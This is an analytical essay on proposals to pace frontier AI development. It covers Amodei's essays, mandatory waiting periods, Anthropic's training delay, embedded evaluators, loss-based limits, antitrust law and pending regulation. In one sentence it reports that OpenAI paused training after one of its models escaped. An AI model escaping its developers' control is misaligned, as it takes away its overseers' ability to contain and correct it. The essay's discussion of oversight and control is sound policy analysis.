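With *T* = 12 and *L* = 6, the Americans must work at more than two thirds of full speed, and they gain at most six months for safety research. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a lead that long.

The public evidence suggests a shorter American lead. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, though American developers may be further ahead with unreleased models. Slowing American development would also slow Chinese developers if they train partly on the answers of American models, as Anthropic alleges. Better security against theft and tighter limits on chip exports would also help preserve the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrain China, including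 one on chip security.

### The November sequel

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for American legislation:

- Developers must assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, must test frontier models.
- Every frontier developer must admit embedded evaluators.
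- After training a significantly more capable model, a developer must wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
- The government can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. Anthropic is trying out a shorter version of the rule, waiting 14 days after it trains each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei concedes that this wait is much shorter than the one proposed for law, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. The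 Straits Times sees the gap as a sign of investor pressure on AI developers.

Suppose developing the next model takes ten weeks with the help of the current one, and a newly trained model would make the work go 1.5 times as fast. If the developer uses the new model at once, it finishes in 6.7 weeks. If it waits 14 days before using the new model, it does two weeks of work at the old speed and the remaining eight weeks' worth in 5.3 weeks, so it finishes in 7.3 weeks, about five days later. A 60-day wait would delay it by about three weeks. With a 90-day wait, the developer would finish the next model before it could start using the new one.

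Over several generations of models, these delays add up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from AI Futures Project, uses a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each waiting period if it applied throughout the coming acceleration:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
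|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |

These are medians from wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. In its own experiment, Anthropic presumably decides which models advance the frontier.

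### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment weren't good enough by January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two assessments are compatible because six weeks can change which company is ahead without much affecting when the first dangerous model arrives, especially if research continues during the delay. Amodei writes in a footnote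 that Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, "but far from all", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

If a frontier model also reaches customers six weeks late, it could lose about 34 percent of its lifetime revenue in a market that isn't growing, or about 25 percent in one that triples every year. These estimates are based on Zhang and colleagues' figures for how quickly models lose business on OpenRouter. Any research that Anthropic completes during the delay will reduce the loss.

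Anthropic also gave up some of its capacity for building models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in recent months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei said the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

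Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise isn't a reliable measure of what investors thought of the delay, because it might have been a response to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have valued better security or welcomed a sign that Anthropic was in a position to wait.

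### Who can verify a slowdown

Outsiders can't see when a company had planned to start a training run or which model its researchers are using, so verification depends on people inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

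OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication. These terms are better than the ones METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's staff had to approve the report.

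Delayed publication could be a bigger problem than redaction for checking a slowdown, because a company that broke an agreement could build a lead before its rivals found out. Redactions can also hide the most useful numbers. Even Cotra, who works for METR, had not seen the unredacted version of its report on Anthropic. METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle notice if one sped up while the other held back, but confidentiality rules might prevent it from warning either.

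### OpenAI's proposal and the other developers

OpenAI paused some training again in late September, after another escape by one of its models. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed using this measure to set common limits. Each developer would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone.

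Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is

−ln *p*

and the pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 on it, while at 80 percent the loss is only 0.22.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too. Anthropic did so on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published its loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and described this as "responding in kind". Anthropic therefore copied OpenAI's safety practice, though publishing a curve is a much smaller sacrifice than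 delaying a model, and such copying is harder to establish for the model restrictions earlier in the year.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also doubts that limiting loss is enough. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differed little in loss, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

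Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by comparing each company's models only with that company's earlier ones, but then it couldn't easily set the same limit for all companies.

There is less public evidence of restraint at Google, xAI and Meta. Google had Gemini 4 models close to the frontier by late October. In November, Musk predicted that xAI's next major model, Grok 5, would pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK. The forecast fits poorly with his recent endorsement of a slower race, although a developer that is behind can catch up without moving the frontier. None of the leaders whose same-day endorsements Berkowitz reported was from Meta.

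### Whether anything slowed

The leading developers' release dates don't settle the question:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Weeks since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Early July | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | About 8 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By 17 November | At most 11 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Start of September | About 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | About 10 |

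The gap between OpenAI's releases may have grown by up to three weeks, while Anthropic's shrank by about two. Two gaps per company are too few to show a trend. Release dates also reflect restraint only after a delay, because the models released in November may have finished much of their training before the essay. Anthropic's postponed run will affect releases only in 2027.

Capability scores show no slowdown either. The best public score on Epoch AI's index rose 13 points from June to November, from 161 to 174, compared with a usual rate of about 14 points a year. A single score can be uncertain by several points, so this isn't firm evidence of an acceleration, but the rise would be surprising if the frontier had slowed much.

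METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss data suggests a much sharper acceleration. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 50 percent, its successor would give it about 51 percent after a year at the old rate, or about 58 percent after a year at the new rate.

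The faster decline began seven months before Amodei's essay, so it supports the essay's premise but can't show whether the essay had any effect. The figure of seven may also exaggerate how unusual the recent pace is. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model from about March 2026. If so, the old rate was abnormally slow, and part of the new rate reflects catching up. The test also used only a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

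Broader measures of capability, including Epoch AI's index, don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note of 5 December, METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. A model can get better at predicting text without getting proportionally better at using a long answer to solve a problem.

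### The critics

On the day the first essay appeared, David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example through rules that new competitors can't afford to follow.

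Anthropic's November delay partly answers that challenge, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that might gain much more from favourable rules. The proposals themselves are mixed evidence. Compulsory risk assessments and licensed testing have fixed costs, which large developers can more easily afford. But the waiting period would apply only to significantly more capable models, so it would restrict the leading developers most and could help others catch up.

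Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures Project consider the proposals too weak. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the group would have American developers resume, but go as slowly as they could without losing.

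Lifland's argument exposes a weakness in Amodei's. A modest lead and export controls might provide most of the time needed if making AI safe takes a year or two, but no plausible lead is long enough if it takes a decade. In that case, success would depend on the third step. Nobody can say with confidence how long the research will take. But an American pause would use up the lead during negotiations, so Lifland's plan relies heavily on recognising quickly whether China will agree.

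Lifland also disagrees about how to slow down. Amodei's fifth principle would require someone to judge whether a developer's safety measures had kept up with its models' capabilities, and risk assessment isn't yet advanced enough to settle disputes about this. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, but still supports giving the government power to block models, because that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

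Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind both essays. Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, most powerfully when it leads the field. But he admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If that's right, raising rivals to those standards doesn't make up for the faster development. Amodei also says the strategy works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

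Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the second essay, some of them arguing that the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Days before its stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day of the debut.

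Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the speed of model development matters less than either side assumes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They want institutional reform and more investment in society's ability to withstand harm. Their argument is more persuasive for jobs and economic growth, which depend on businesses changing how they work, than for accidents inside a developer's laboratory, which can happen before any customer adopts the model.

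## Antitrust law and rules binding all developers

The second step of the plan in Amodei's September essay, common limits on the pace of AI development, would require competitors to agree. Such agreements may violate American antitrust law, and six days after the essay appeared, subscribers sued four AI companies for allegedly making one. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a law that binds every developer, because companies that obey the same law aren't making an agreement with each other. But most of the rules now in force or under discussion cover testing and reporting, and don't limit the pace of development.

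### Why an agreement to slow down is legally risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as covering only unreasonable restraints. The section also covers only agreements, so a developer that decides alone to stop training for a year doesn't violate it, and neither does a rival that notices and independently does the same.

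Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers are unlawful in themselves, or "per se". A plaintiff has to prove only that the companies agreed, and the court won't consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can reply that the agreement also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could build alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

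It is unclear which test a court would apply to an agreement to limit training. Such an agreement resembles a cap on output, which is normally unlawful regardless of its effects, but judges are reluctant to condemn unfamiliar kinds of agreement without examining their effects.

Safety is a weak defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Congress had chosen competition as the general policy, so companies could defend an agreement by arguing that it promotes competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

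The argument for pacing closely resembles the engineers' argument in the 1978 case, since developers say that rivalry makes them move too fast. They could argue instead that common safety tests help buyers compare products, or that customers will buy more AI if they trust it. Those arguments support a testing standard much better than a cap on training. A court might also distinguish the 1978 case because it concerned prices, although customers also lose when products improve more slowly.

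The worry that companies will agree to slow down the wrong things also has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. An agreement among AI developers that fixed one common level of safeguards could similarly discourage a developer from exceeding it.

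### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September in the federal court for Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

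The plaintiffs allege that subscribers get less for their money if models improve more slowly than they would under competition. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

To win, plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. Public statements can be evidence of one, but the companies will presumably reply that three executives agreed with an opinion and did not commit their companies to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting a real agreement, because rivals often behave alike for their own reasons. The July statement may be weak evidence too, since the law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government.

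The plaintiffs must then show that the agreement was unreasonable and that it harmed them. Harm looks harder to show, because capability scores rose unusually fast between June and November and many prices fell. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model is a definite delay, but Anthropic presents it as its own decision, and customers won't notice it until 2027.

Even so, the possible damages could worry a company's lawyers, because successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their loss. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less. Each subscriber would have lost $12 over a year. Ten million subscribers would have lost $120 million and could recover $360 million.

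By early December there was no public sign of a ruling. The first serious test will probably be a motion to dismiss, when the court would decide whether the complaint describes an agreement. If the case survives, the companies may have to hand over internal messages about their plans, and that could discourage safety talks long before any verdict.

### The request for a waiver

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, asking the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving the public more confidence.

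A company can admit outside evaluators, publish test results and delay its own models without consulting its rivals. It needs protection from antitrust law mainly if it wants to negotiate with them over how fast they should all develop AI.

Officials criticized the request. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He argued that the regulations would keep out challengers, and stressed that this was his personal opinion. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking an exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, much broader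 than the one Amodei publicly requested.

Critics outside the government were just as harsh. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks without it. Congress had earlier been less hostile. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill.

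For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from the authorities. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another worried that if officials could weigh safety against competition, they would soon be weighing every other fashionable goal too, and doubted that the *Professional Engineers* decision permits such weighing. Only one of the seven quoted answers left room for a formal exemption. The Chamber chose the panel, so the answers may not represent the whole profession.

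Several panellists suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure developers about prosecution, but private plaintiffs, such as ChatGPT subscribers, could still sue, so guidance alone would leave much of the risk in place.

### Which kinds of cooperation are safest

Antitrust law leaves room for a good deal of joint safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller), an antitrust lawyer argues that developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The legal risk depends mainly on how directly the cooperation restricts competition. The ratings below are rough judgements based on general antitrust doctrine.

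| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Very low | Everyone can use it, and nobody gives up competing |
| Jointly asking Congress for regulation | Very low | The law protects petitions to the government |
| Warning rivals about attacks and accidents | Low | Companies share security facts, not business plans |
| Setting common safety tests | Low to moderate | The tests help buyers but could exclude competitors |
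| Telling rivals about launch dates or training plans | High | Rivals can use the information to coordinate |
| Agreeing to test every model for a minimum period | High | Customers get new products later |
| Agreeing on a training limit | Very high | The companies stop competing to build better models |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some extra protection to joint research and to organisations that set standards. It requires courts to judge their conduct by its effects, and participants who notify the authorities are generally liable only for actual damages instead of triple. Developers could probably use it for a joint laboratory to study how to detect deceptive models. But it excludes most agreements that restrict what the members research separately, so it would be little help with an agreement to limit training.

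Verifying a slowdown can also create antitrust risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a slower pace only if each notices quickly when the other breaks the agreement. Price-fixing cartels need the same kind of information, which is why antitrust authorities dislike rivals exchanging it. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it told each company how fast the other was moving, it could help a slowdown last, but it could also give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement. An evaluator that reported to a government agency would carry less legal risk.

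Gan suggests treating standards for safety and research pace differently from agreements on price or output. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from research to serving customers, so customers lose future capability but have more computing power available at each level of capability. But the model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall. Gan doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

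### The White House Accord

On 29 September, eleven days after the subscribers sued, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the two-page accord isn't limited to AI that surpasses people.

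The companies agreed to establish four layers of control over their frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into systems unintentionally.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
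- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, doesn't limit the speed of development, and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

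Anthropic and OpenAI already used outside evaluators, so the accord means more new work for companies that had done less. An auditor who found serious faults could also persuade a company's board to delay a model, even without legal power to block its release.

Gan nevertheless predicts that the accord won't slow the race. Under the accord, every developer can still choose how much computing power to use for capability research and has as much to gain from finishing early as before.

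Better safety work could still reduce the danger. If the audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and developers kept to their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, developers instead raise the share of their computing power used for research from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent. Making the four layers compulsory by law would not change this result.

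This prediction follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions, since the accord has no terms on speed and the model doesn't include auditors or boards. It is a good reason to doubt that audits alone will slow anyone down, but it can't be used to estimate how often an audit would stop a dangerous project.

The accord doesn't solve the antitrust problem either. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the signatories' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. A president's encouragement isn't a reliable defence. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that said officials had known of and accepted their price-fixing.

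### What binding rules would change

One member of the Chamber's panel opposed an antitrust exemption because they thought it better to regulate AI in advance. A rule that binds every competitor removes the need for a private agreement, but it slows the race only if it also reduces what a developer gains by being early.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it does | Effect on the gain from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
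| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Sets up controls and audits | None |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Mostly requires disclosure | Small |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that supply powerful general-purpose models in the EU | Requires risk assessment and safeguards | Moderate, if regulators use their powers |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers of the models it covers | Sets up evaluations and lets the government block dangerous models | Small unless the government blocks a model |
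| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Developers of the models it covers | Requires approval before release | Reduces the gain from an early launch |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of the models it covers | Adds government evaluators, liability and possible limits on capability growth | Potentially large |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also tell the state about serious safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after release, and xAI published Grok 4's six weeks after release. The law now prohibits such delays for the new models it covers.

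But under SB 53, each company largely writes the framework that California enforces. OpenAI can keep a clause that allows weaker safeguards when a rival behaves worse, and Anthropic can revise its policy if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the law works mainly through publicity.

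The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but the AI Act binds any company that supplies a powerful general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Signing the code gives developers a recognised way to comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter goes well beyond disclosure. Signatories must decide what level of risk is acceptable and not proceed with a model that exceeds it, although they make the first judgement themselves.

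Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover. That cap can be low for a fast-growing company. Three percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is about $138 million, less than it earned in an average day of the third quarter of 2026. The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model is a more serious threat, because it could take away the sales that made a hurried launch worthwhile.

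The three congressional proposals go further than California. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could stop a dangerous model, and would leave stronger state laws in place. None had passed by 4 December. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know what would lead the government to block its model.

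Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released. Developers would gain less by rushing tests, especially if the regulator returned incomplete applications. But they could still use an unapproved model internally to build the next one, and Gan models developers as racing in research rather than in product launches. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is aimed at that internal use.

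The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Gan's common rule because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability would give developers a reason to take into account more of the danger their research creates for others, but only up to a point, since a bankrupt company can't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

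Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the measures would begin in mid-2028, well after the period in which Amodei fears a serious disaster. Trump, who has rejected calls for AI regulation, would also have to sign it unless Congress overrode a veto.

### Objections to binding rules

Ferguson's objection that regulation protects large companies from challengers rests partly on the size of compliance costs relative to revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but only 0.03 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. SB 53 reduces the burden on smaller companies by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Compliance is also unlikely to be the main barrier to entry, because a frontier training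 run costs far more than $20 million.

Licensing could be a bigger barrier than paperwork if established companies helped write the tests. A binding law at least wouldn't need the antitrust exemption that made Ferguson most suspicious. Even a rule that kept competitors out might improve safety, because fewer developers means less danger in Gan's model, though customers could pay higher prices.

Rules can also fail to reach foreign developers. The EU partly addresses this by regulating every developer that enters its market, and Congress could do the same for models sold in the United States. Neither can do much about a Chinese open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Such models are only months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so a domestic rule could gain some time, but not years. Amodei combines his proposals with export controls and welcomes White House steps towards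 a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline might help both governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country's developers work.

The remaining worry is that an approval system would keep useful products from customers. Each week of waiting would hold back security teams that could use a better model to find flaws and laboratories that could use it for research. Developers' commercial losses would be smaller than Zhang and colleagues' estimates for a single delayed model suggest, because most of that loss comes from rivals' newer models, which a common rule would also delay. Developers also delayed models by several weeks in 2026 without visibly losing their place in the market, but those delays are poor evidence about a permanent approval system, because an agency short of expert staff could take much longer. Leading developers release a new model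 every two or three months, so a six-month review would leave the public using models several generations behind the ones inside the companies.
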